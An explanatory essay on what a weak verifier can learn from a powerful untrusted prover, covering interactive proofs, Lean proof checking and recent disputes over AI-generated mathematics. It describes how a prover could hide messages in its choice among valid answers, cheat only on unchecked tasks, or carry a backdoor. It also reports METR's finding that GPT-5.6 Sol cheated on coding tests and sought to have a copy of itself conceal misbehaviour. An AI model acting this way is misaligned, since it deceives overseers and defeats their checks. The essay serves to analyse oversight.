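# What a limited verifier can establish about a powerful prover it does not trust

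## What are a prover, a verifier and a proof?

In theoretical computer science, a proof is an exchange between two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier that it is true. The prover may have far more computing power than the verifier, and it may lie. The verifier doesn't have time to redo the prover's work, so it must accept or reject the claim based on what the prover sends. Cryptographers and complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked out in detail which claims a weak verifier can check this way. People who study AI have become interested in these results because an AI system may give answers that its users could not have found and cannot easily recheck.

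The simplest proofs need only one message. Take the claim that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that a high-school contest once gave him five minutes to factor this number. He looked for a clever way, began dividing by small numbers too late, and missed the problem. The clever way did exist, as Pomerance goes on to explain:

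8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Once someone has written down 83 × 97, one multiplication is enough to check the claim. The check is the same whether the factors came from this trick, from trying the 23 primes up to 83 in order, or from a lucky guess.

The pair of factors is a certificate, or witness, a string that lets a verifier confirm a claim without further help. Babai and Moran (1988) write that in such classical proofs, "the verifier does not ask how he [the prover] got it". The check works because it has two properties. Completeness means that a prover who knows the factors of a composite number can convince the verifier, and every composite number has such a pair. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier that a prime number is composite, because a prime has no such pair.

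The verifier learns much less from a rejection. If a prover offers 7 × 1150 as proof that 8051 is composite, the verifier rejects it because the product is 8050, but 8051 is still composite.

### From certificates to conversations

Two papers presented at a symposium in Providence, Rhode Island, in May 1985 independently introduced proofs by conversation. They were *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) and *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (Babai, 1985). Goldwasser and colleagues compared a certificate to a proof in a book, whose author has to answer every possible question in advance. They wanted to capture the proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt. Babai cast the verifier as King Arthur, who tosses coins, and the prover as the magician Merlin, who has unlimited intellect but whom Arthur does not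 trust.

According to Babai and Moran, Babai wanted to go only slightly beyond certificates, to cover some problems about matrix groups that had no known short certificates. Goldwasser and her co-authors wanted to cover the widest possible class of claims that a verifier can check efficiently, and to measure how much knowledge a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim. Their verifier may keep its coin tosses secret, while Merlin sees all of Arthur's. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved a year later that this secrecy does not enlarge the set of provable claims.

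*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses a taste test to show how random choices and questions can help a verifier. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one drink into each of two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla tastes both and names them, and they repeat this 50 times. If she can taste the difference, she is right every time. If she cannot, she has to guess, and the probability that she is right in all 50 rounds is 2⁻⁵⁰, which is less than one in a quadrillion. Arthur ends up convinced that Marla has an ability he may lack himself, though he can no longer be completely certain.

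### One honest prover, every dishonest one

To define such proofs exactly, complexity theorists express every claim as the statement that a string x belongs to a set of strings L, called a language. For the claim that 8051 is composite, x is the string "8051" and L is the set of composite numbers. The notation ⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1 means that the verifier V accepts x after exchanging messages with the prover P. V must finish in time polynomial in the length of x, a notion the next part explains. Lecture notes from Stanford state the two conditions as follows.

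- **Completeness:** for every x in L, Pr[⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3.
- **Soundness:** for every x outside L and every prover P\*, Pr[⟨P\*, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ 1/3.

Completeness concerns only the honest prover P, which follows the protocol, while soundness concerns every prover P\*, including those that ignore the protocol and send whatever might make the verifier accept.

If completeness had to hold for every prover, no protocol could satisfy it, since a prover can always stay silent or send nonsense in support of a true claim. If soundness had to hold only for the honest prover, the verifier could ask whether the claim is true and believe the answer. This worthless protocol would satisfy both conditions, because an honest prover never says yes to a false claim. The verifier is protected only because soundness must hold for every prover. For the same reason, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff remark in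 *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of their paper, the verifier need not trust the machine it talks to or even know its program, and only has to trust its own coin tosses.

The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional. A verifier can reduce its chance of error by running the protocol many times with fresh coins and taking the majority outcome. After 1,001 runs, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in 10²⁴, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent trials).

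The soundness error is the probability, over the verifier's coins, that the verifier accepts a false claim. It differs from the probability that an accepted claim is false, which also depends on how often provers make false claims. If a verifier with a soundness error of 1/3 receives only false claims, it will accept some of them, and every claim it accepts will be false. Repetition makes these errors rarer, but any claim the verifier still accepts will be false.

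### Polynomial time and the complexity classes

The verifier's time limit depends on the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of symbols in the input. Whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time matters little for a four-digit number like 8051, but a great deal for a 300-digit product of two 150-digit primes. Schoolbook multiplication confirms the factors with 22,500 single-digit products, while trial division would go through more than 10¹⁴⁶ primes before reaching one of them.

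Polynomial time is a generous standard for what is feasible, since it includes running times as long as n⁹⁹. But *Complexity Theory* (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012) observes that most natural problems with polynomial-time algorithms have fast ones, with running times of about n⁴ or less.

A complexity class is the set of problems that can be handled within a given limit on time or memory. The seven classes in the table are enough to classify the claims a prover might make. As before, n is the length of the input, and "exponential" means 2 raised to some fixed power of n.

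| Class | What membership means | Example of a claim | Larger classes that strictly contain it | Larger classes that may turn out to equal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A program decides the claim in polynomial time | This number is prime | EXP, NEXP, RE | NP, coNP, PSPACE |
| NP | Every true claim has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | Some choice of true and false for the variables makes this logical formula true | NEXP, RE | PSPACE, EXP |
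| coNP | Every false claim has a refutation that a program can check in polynomial time | No choice of true and false makes this formula true | NEXP, RE | PSPACE, EXP |
| PSPACE | A program decides the claim with a polynomial amount of memory | For every x there is a y such that for every z (and so on) this formula is true | RE | EXP, NEXP |
| EXP | A program decides the claim in exponential time | This program of length n stops within 2ⁿ steps | RE | NEXP |
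| NEXP | Every true claim has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time | Some input makes this program of length n answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps | RE | none |
| RE | A program eventually confirms every true claim, but may run forever on a false one | This program stops at some point | none | none |

NP is the class of claims with short certificates. It includes the claim that a number is composite, for which the number's factors serve as a certificate. This claim no longer needs a prover, because primality is also in P. *CSE322 Theory of Comput. (L25)*, a page of lecture notes from IIIT Delhi, dates that result to 2002. A program can therefore tell in polynomial time that a large number is composite without finding its factors. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer, so the certificate still contains something the verifier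 could not have produced.

The difficulty with coNP is showing that something does not exist. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) tells a fable in which King Arthur asks for a seating plan that puts each of 150 knights between two neighbours with whom he is at peace. If a plan exists, Merlin can draw it and Arthur can check it chair by chair. If none exists, Merlin sees this at once but has nothing short to show Arthur, and there are 150! arrangements to rule out, a number with 263 digits. The claim that a plan exists is in NP, and the claim that none exists is in coNP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

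Only some of these classes have been proved different from one another. Machines with enough extra time can provably decide more problems, which separates P from EXP and NP from NEXP. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, which separates RE from everything above it in the table. But nobody has shown that P differs from NP, that PSPACE differs from EXP, or that EXP differs from NEXP. Since P lies inside PSPACE, PSPACE lies inside EXP, and P is not EXP, at least one of those two inclusions must be strict, but nobody knows which. Many statements about what a limited verifier cannot check therefore rest on conjectures, though researchers widely believe them.

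### Two senses of "unbounded"

Writers on this subject use "unbounded" for both the power of a prover and the length of a computation, and confusing the two leads to mistakes.

A prover of unbounded power can compute anything instantly. Goldwasser and colleagues gave their prover "infinite power" in this sense. In the soundness condition, this is the most cautious assumption possible, because a guarantee that holds against an unbounded prover also holds against every weaker one, including machines that nobody has built yet. In the completeness condition, the assumption is merely convenient, and it can make a protocol impractical because the honest prover may need more time than anyone has.

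Beyond a certain point, extra computing power doesn't help the prover. Arora and Barak note that, for any given verifier, a machine with polynomial memory can compute the prover's best strategy. It goes through the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, reusing its memory for each. So interactive proofs with a single prover and a polynomial-time verifier can establish only claims in PSPACE, and it turned out that every claim in PSPACE has such a proof.

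A computation has unbounded length if nobody can say in advance how long it will run. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to some conjecture and stop when it finds one. If it stops after t steps, anyone can confirm this by running it for t steps, which is why the claim "it stops" belongs to RE. But no general method can calculate an upper bound on t from a program's text, so even after a trillion steps we may not know whether the search will ever stop.

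Allender and colleagues distinguish between accepting a language and deciding it. A machine accepts a language if it answers yes to exactly the members of that language, and decides the language if it also halts on every other input. Complexity theory is restricted to machines that always halt.

A verifier cannot always benefit from a prover's power. A prover of unlimited power might be able to determine whether the search will ever stop, but a polynomial-time verifier that questions only this prover has no general way to check the answer, because the halting problem lies outside PSPACE.

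### After the verifier accepts

When a verifier accepts 83 × 97, it learns that 8051 is composite and also learns the factors, which the claim did not state. When Arthur accepts Marla's claim after 50 correct answers, he learns that she can tell the drinks apart, with a tiny chance of error, but not how she does it. Both verifiers did everything the theory requires, and the provers may be far more powerful than the verifiers. Neither protocol tests whether the prover deserves trust on any other subject.

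## What does an accepted proof say about the prover?

Soundness protects the verifier against every prover, including one that lies whenever it benefits from lying. Because the check works equally well on honest and dishonest provers, the verifier learns little about the prover's honesty by accepting a proof.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, makes this exact. Call a prover trustworthy if its conduct would be acceptable on matters that nobody checks. Before any proof arrives, the verifier holds some odds that the prover is trustworthy. After it accepts a proof,

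new odds = old odds × Pr[accept | trustworthy] / Pr[accept | untrustworthy].

Suppose the claim is that 8051 is composite, and the prover knows the factors. A trustworthy prover sends 83 × 97, and so does an untrustworthy one, because a false answer would gain it nothing. The verifier accepts both with probability 1, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds that the prover is trustworthy don't change.

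By the same formula, Marla's 50 correct answers in the taste test multiply the odds in favour of her claim by 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, but they don't change the odds that she will repay the money she owes Arthur.

An accepted proof is slight evidence that the prover is trustworthy, since an untrustworthy prover may also be careless. If one in ten of an untrustworthy prover's claims is false and the verifier rejects those, while a trustworthy prover makes only true claims, one acceptance multiplies the odds that the prover is trustworthy by 1/0.9. This raises a probability of 50% to about 53%. Acceptance can also be evidence of ability, though it is weaker than it seems. Someone who sends the factors of a 300-digit number may have a fast factoring method, or may have made the number by multiplying two primes.

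### A schedule that passes every check

Suppose a hospital asks a powerful prover for next week's nursing schedule. A simple program checks the schedule against written rules: three nurses on every shift, nobody on two shifts in a row, and no work during leave. The check is perfectly sound, but it still leaves the prover considerable freedom to choose among the schedules that pass.

The prover can choose which true claims to prove. Say the hospital also wants to know which of its 20 wards have enough staff, and the prover has worked out that 17 do and three don't. It proves that the 17 have enough and sends nothing about the other three. Every proof is valid, but a manager who sees only the proofs may conclude that staffing is fine. The definition of a proof doesn't require the prover to offer one. The hospital can do better by asking about each ward and demanding a proof of either "enough"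 or "not enough". That works only where both answers have proofs, and the prover can still report that it found neither. A weak verifier has no general way to tell whether such a prover is unable to answer or unwilling.

The prover also chooses among valid answers. If 1,024 schedules satisfy the rules, the prover decides which one the hospital gets, and since 1,024 = 2¹⁰, nobody checks the 10 bits of information in that choice. The prover could use them to give one nurse every unpopular shift that the rules allow. It could also number the acceptable schedules from 0 to 1,023 and use its choice to send a message to an accomplice who knows the numbering. A year of weekly schedules would carry 520 bits, enough for 65 characters of ordinary text.

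The hospital could leave the prover no choice by requiring the first acceptable schedule in dictionary order. The verifier can check directly that a schedule obeys the rules, but to confirm that it is the first, it must also know that no earlier schedule obeys them. This is a coNP claim, and such claims have no known short certificates in general. With 30 nurses and 21 shifts a week, there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to put three nurses on each shift, so the verifier can't search through them. The figure of 1,024 acceptable schedules also depends on a claim of this kind, that there is no 1,025th.

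Requiring a canonical answer works for some problems. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors in ascending order, and a program can quickly check that each factor is prime, so a prover asked for the factors of 8051 in this form can give only one acceptable answer. The hospital can also narrow the prover's choice by adding rules. If a rule about sharing weekends fairly cuts the acceptable schedules from 1,024 to 16, the unchecked part falls from 10 bits to 4.

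The verifier also cannot see what else the prover does. The prover might copy patient records while it prepares the schedule, and the schedule would look the same. If the prover is an AI model, it might contain a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret input triggers.

Finally, the rules may fail to capture what the hospital wanted. Suppose they count trainees as nurses. The prover can then put three trainees on a night shift, and the verifier will accept. The verifier has correctly established that the schedule satisfies the rules, but the hospital wanted a schedule that keeps patients safe. This difference between the proved statement and the desired property is called the specification gap. A better proof of the same statement doesn't narrow it. Somebody has to compare the rules with their purpose, which is usually not written in a form a program can read.

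### Checking one task in twenty

Often a verifier can't check every task, so it checks a random sample. If it checks each task with probability 5%, a prover that cheats on one task has a 95% chance of escaping detection. A prover that cheats on 10 tasks has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance. The prover would have to cheat on 45 tasks before its chance of escaping dropped to 10%. To have a 95% chance of catching a prover that cheats on 10 tasks, the verifier would have to check about 26% of all tasks.

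Spot checks therefore limit frequent cheating but do little to prevent rare cheating. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one cheat can do. A handful of bad translations in a batch of 10,000 product labels may not matter, but a single bad change among 10,000 to a power station's software might.

The threat of a penalty can help. If a prover gains g from one successful cheat and loses L if the verifier catches it, it expects to profit only when 0.95g is more than 0.05L, or L is less than 19g. A verifier that can impose a loss 20 times the gain will deter a prover that calculates this way. It won't deter one that has nothing to lose, or one that expects a single success to put it beyond punishment. All these figures assume that the prover can't tell which tasks the verifier will check. If it can, it will cheat only on the others and never be caught.

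### A long record of accepted proofs

It seems reasonable to trust a prover partly because of its past work, as people do with accountants and bridge builders. If 0.3% of a prover's submissions were faulty, the chance of 1,000 clean results in a row would be only about 5%. So after 1,000 acceptances and no rejections, a verifier has good grounds to think that the prover rarely submits faulty proofs of that kind. Even 100 acceptances in a row multiply the odds against its being the careless prover described earlier, whose claims were false one time in ten, by more than 37,000.

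But a prover that cheats only when cheating can succeed has no reason to submit a false claim to a sound verifier, so its record will be as clean as a trustworthy prover's. Trustworthiness concerns how a prover behaves when nobody checks, and a record of only checked claims contains no examples of that behavior.

Random spot checks give better evidence about the prover. If the prover can't tell which tasks the verifier will check, its conduct on the sample is representative of its conduct on the rest. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 out of 20,000 tasks and finds no fault. It can then be fairly confident that the prover cheated on no more than about 60 of the 20,000, though even one of those could do great harm.

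The inference fails when future cases differ from the sample. The developer may replace the model with a new version, or the prover may have chosen which claims went into the record. A prover that behaves well when little is at stake may also be waiting for a task where it would gain more from cheating than it would lose in reputation. For example, a thousand honest answers about nursing schedules are poor evidence of what the prover will do with access to the hospital's bank account.

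### What Lean checks and what it trusts

People now apply these ideas to AI systems on a large scale in mathematics. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or an AI model can write a fully formal theorem and proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of Lean's logic. Other programs can use any method to search for the steps, because the kernel checks the result. A formal proof is thus a much longer certificate of the same kind as 83 × 97.

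The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The soundness condition reflects the same caution, since it covers every prover. The manual describes four checks of increasing strength.

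| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given the files it imports | The meaning of the statement, the authors of the imported files, and the axioms they declared |
| Listing the axioms | Exposes unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere in the material the theorem depends on | The meaning of the statement and the honesty of the authors |
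| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches some code that slips unchecked theorems past it | The meaning of the statement, and that no author was cunning enough to forge the stored files or change how Lean reads the statement |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and compares its statement with a copy that the user wrote | The meaning of the user's copy, the sealed environment, the tool itself and Lean's logic |

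The third check needs its caveat because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can do anything the user's account allows. A malicious prover could therefore attack the verifier's computer with the same file that contains its proof. Comparator guards against such attacks. It can also pass the proof to nanoda, an independently written checker, so that a bug in the kernel is not enough to let a bad proof through. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, if Comparator succeeds and its assumptions hold, the theorem has the same statement as the user's copy, it relies on no axioms beyond those the user permitted, and the kernel accepts its proof.

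Some of the remaining assumptions are very safe. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent as long as standard set theory, extended with some axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. The weak assumption, which appears in every row of the table, is that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. The kernel can confirm that a theorem about an object called "YangMillsTheory" follows from the definitions in the file, but only a reader who knows the physics can judge whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory.

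### When the formal theorem is not the intended one

A mathematical announcement usually has several layers: a press release, a paper with a theorem and a proof in ordinary language, and a formal statement with a formal proof. The kernel checks only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. People have found mismatches between all of the other layers.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might think the original argument was correct.

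They found something similar in a much more important case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different calculation. A later estimate also differs between the two versions in both statement and proof.

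Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper's proof is right, though they do not claim the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code certifies the theorem, but someone still has to referee the written proof, which mathematicians are trying to learn from. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't stop an expert from carefully checking one particular theorem.

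A gap between the formal statement and the intended theorem is more serious, because the certificate may then be for the wrong claim. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Five physicists agreed to examine it. They spent the first weeks on whether the theorem proved was the one announced, a question that no proof assistant could settle (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

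According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Lean code ran to about a million lines, and the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. We would expect this from the theory of certificates, since they could check the statement by reading it and let the kernel check the proof.

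Critics then disputed the theorem's connection to the prize problem. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a further property called a mass gap. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, points out that this description excludes existence proofs that show a series of approximations has some limit without establishing the properties the limit should have. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, so OpenAI was misleading when it presented the result as part of the prize problem. Jaffe sits on the committee that approved the proof. The objection doesn't affect the formal theorem, because it concerns what the prize problem asks for.

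In an earlier case, which involved no formal proof, an OpenAI manager wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions in published papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems, had marked them "open" only to mean that he did not know of a solution. Checking the solutions line by line would not have shown that the problems had already been solved.

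### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an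 internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Infobae reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found only seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

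The verified 42% can't serve as a spot check on the rest because the results weren't chosen at random. OpenAI formalised the ones it could or wanted to, and proofs with errors are harder to formalise than sound ones. Each Lean proof supports only its own theorem, so the other manuscripts still need to be examined.

The release is also a clear case of selective proving. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 722 manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Failures on other problems don't make a valid proof less valid, but anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on a new problem needs to know about them.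 OpenAI published the number of attempts, and Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too.

This was an improvement on August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an earlier model. OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A solution costs about $2,000 if the model solved all ten problems it tried, but closer to $200,000 if it tried 1,000, and the ten proofs would look the same in either case.

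The prover, an AI model, may even have posed the problems itself. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they suspected this because some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point.

### When the checker is a set of tests

Most work AI systems do has no formal specification for a kernel to check. Developers rely on tests instead, and a program can pass its tests without doing what they wanted. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

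METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

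The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the lowest figure may be too low. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success, which pushes that figure up. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

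METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A clean record could therefore come from a model that has stopped cheating or from one that hides it better. METR says no traditional test before release can determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

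## Does proving an answer right prove that a computation was performed?

In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got the expected answer from hidden source code instead of working it out. The answer was right, but METR wanted to know whether the model could do the work, and checking the answer couldn't show that. A prover can make three claims about a calculation, and a proof of one is often mistaken for a proof of another.

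| Claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A statement is true | The smallest prime factor of 8051 is 83 |
| B | Program M, given input x, outputs y within T steps | A program that divides 8051 by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes outputs 83 after 23 divisions |
| C | This prover carried out those steps | This prover made those 23 divisions |

Someone who notices that 8051 = 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as 83 × 97. Both factors are prime, so 83 is the smallest prime factor, and since 83 is the 23rd prime, the program must stop after 23 divisions. This person can prove claims A and B without doing any of the divisions.

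A proof of claim B establishes claim A only if the program is correct. If a programmer left 83 out of the list of primes, the program would output 97, and a proof of that output would be sound even though 97 isn't the smallest prime factor.

Sometimes claim B is what the verifier needs. In the earlier example, the hospital couldn't stop the prover from choosing among 1,024 acceptable schedules. If the hospital instead picks a scheduling program that makes no random choices, and asks for a proof of what that program outputs on this week's data, only one schedule can pass. The prover can then no longer choose a schedule to burden one nurse or send a message, though it could still influence the schedule if it supplies the data.

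### How to check a program's run row by row

To prove claim B, a prover can send an execution trace, the step-by-step record of a program's states from its input to its output. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to x. It starts with a counter i and a sum s, both at 0. At each step it adds 1 to i and then adds the new i to s. It stops when i reaches x and outputs s. For x = 5 the trace is:

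| Step | i | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

The verifier checks that the top row is the correct starting state, that each row follows from the one above it, and that the bottom row has i = 5 and the claimed output. Each check involves at most two rows. If a prover claims that the output is 16 and changes only the bottom row, the last step fails, because 10 + 5 is not 16. If it also changes 10 to 11, the last step passes but the one before it fails, because 6 + 4 is not 11. The prover can move the error further up the table but can't remove it, because the verifier knows what the top row should be.

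In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every claim in NP can be rewritten as a puzzle made of small local conditions. The usual proof starts from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Since the head moves at most one cell per step, the contents of a cell after a step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. A run of T steps fits into a table of about T² cells, so 1,000 steps need about a million. Each cell has a rule of fixed size that involves only a few cells. Together the rules form one long logical formula, and some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies it exactly when a valid trace exists.

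Reading the whole trace takes about as long as running the program, so a verifier that already has the input saves no time by doing so. It can split the checks among many helpers, because each check is independent of the others. Checking only a few random rows will rarely catch a single error. Cryptographers have developed methods called succinct arguments, which encode a trace so that a short proof is enough.

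Even a full and correct trace doesn't establish claim C. A prover that knows the formula s = i(i + 1)/2 can write down any row of the table directly. It can also fill in the rows from bottom to top, or copy them from someone who ran the program. The rows are the same as those from a real run, so they pass the same checks. Claim C depends on who did what and when, while claim B concerns only M, x, y and T and would be true even if nobody had ever run M.

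### Checking a matrix product without computing it

For some calculations, a verifier can check an answer with a small fraction of the computation needed to produce it. Suppose a prover sends a matrix (a table of numbers) W and claims that it equals the product of two n × n matrices, U and V. Computing UV by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² for n = 10,000. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim with much less computation.

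The verifier tosses a coin n times to make a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies V by r, multiplies U by the result, and compares the final product with W times r. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the three products take 3n², or 3 × 10⁸, about 3,300 times fewer than computing UV.

A correct W always passes, because U(Vr) = (UV)r. If W is wrong, then UV − W has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With all the other coin tosses held fixed, changing toss j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of (UV − W)r by a nonzero amount, so that entry can't be zero in both cases. W therefore fails the check for at least one of the two values of toss j, which means that a wrong W passes with probability at most one half.

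For example, let U have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and V have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product W with 51 in place of 50. If r = (1, 0), U(Vr) and Wr both equal (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. If r = (0, 1), U(Vr) is (22, 50) but Wr is (22, 51). Of the four possible columns r, the two that end in 1 reveal the error.

With 20 random columns, the probability that a wrong matrix passes is at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, the check takes 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, about 170 times fewer than schoolbook matrix multiplication takes.

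The verifier then has strong evidence that W = UV, which is a claim of type A. It learns nothing about how the prover got W, because Freivalds' check accepts a correct product however it was obtained. The prover might have used the faster method that Volker Strassen published in 1969, or it might have known the answer in advance. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes recent work on matrices that look random but have a secret key. Anyone with the key can multiply them in close to the time it takes to read them.

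It is less clear how much work checking must save when the prover uses the best possible method. By 2024 the fastest published methods needed about n^2.371 operations, and nobody could rule out methods that come arbitrarily close to n². OpenAI has since claimed that about n^2.25 operations are enough, and in November 2026 it claimed a proof that at least (n^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). If that proof is correct, checking takes fewer operations than computing for large enough matrices, whatever method the prover uses. At n = 10,000 the bound is only 5 × 10⁸, not much more than one Freivalds column requires. The Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, so it is narrower than the paper's claim. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57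 Years* reports that the claim has not yet been independently verified.

### What it means for a prover to know something

A proof of knowledge comes closer to claim C because it concerns the prover. It supports the claim that the prover knows a certificate, not merely that one exists.

The difference matters when a solution obviously exists. Powers of 2 leave 11 different remainders when divided by 23, and one of them is 13, so some exponent w makes 2^w leave the remainder 13. We can easily find w by trying each exponent in turn. With a suitable 600-digit number in place of 23, we could still be sure that w exists, but nobody has published a fast way to find it on an ordinary computer.

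Claus Schnorr devised a three-message protocol that lets a prover show it knows w. Here w is 7, and all powers of 2 and 13 stand for their remainders after division by 23.

1. The prover picks a random secret number k, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover sends k + cw = 4 + 21 = 25. Since the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, it can send the remainder 3 instead.

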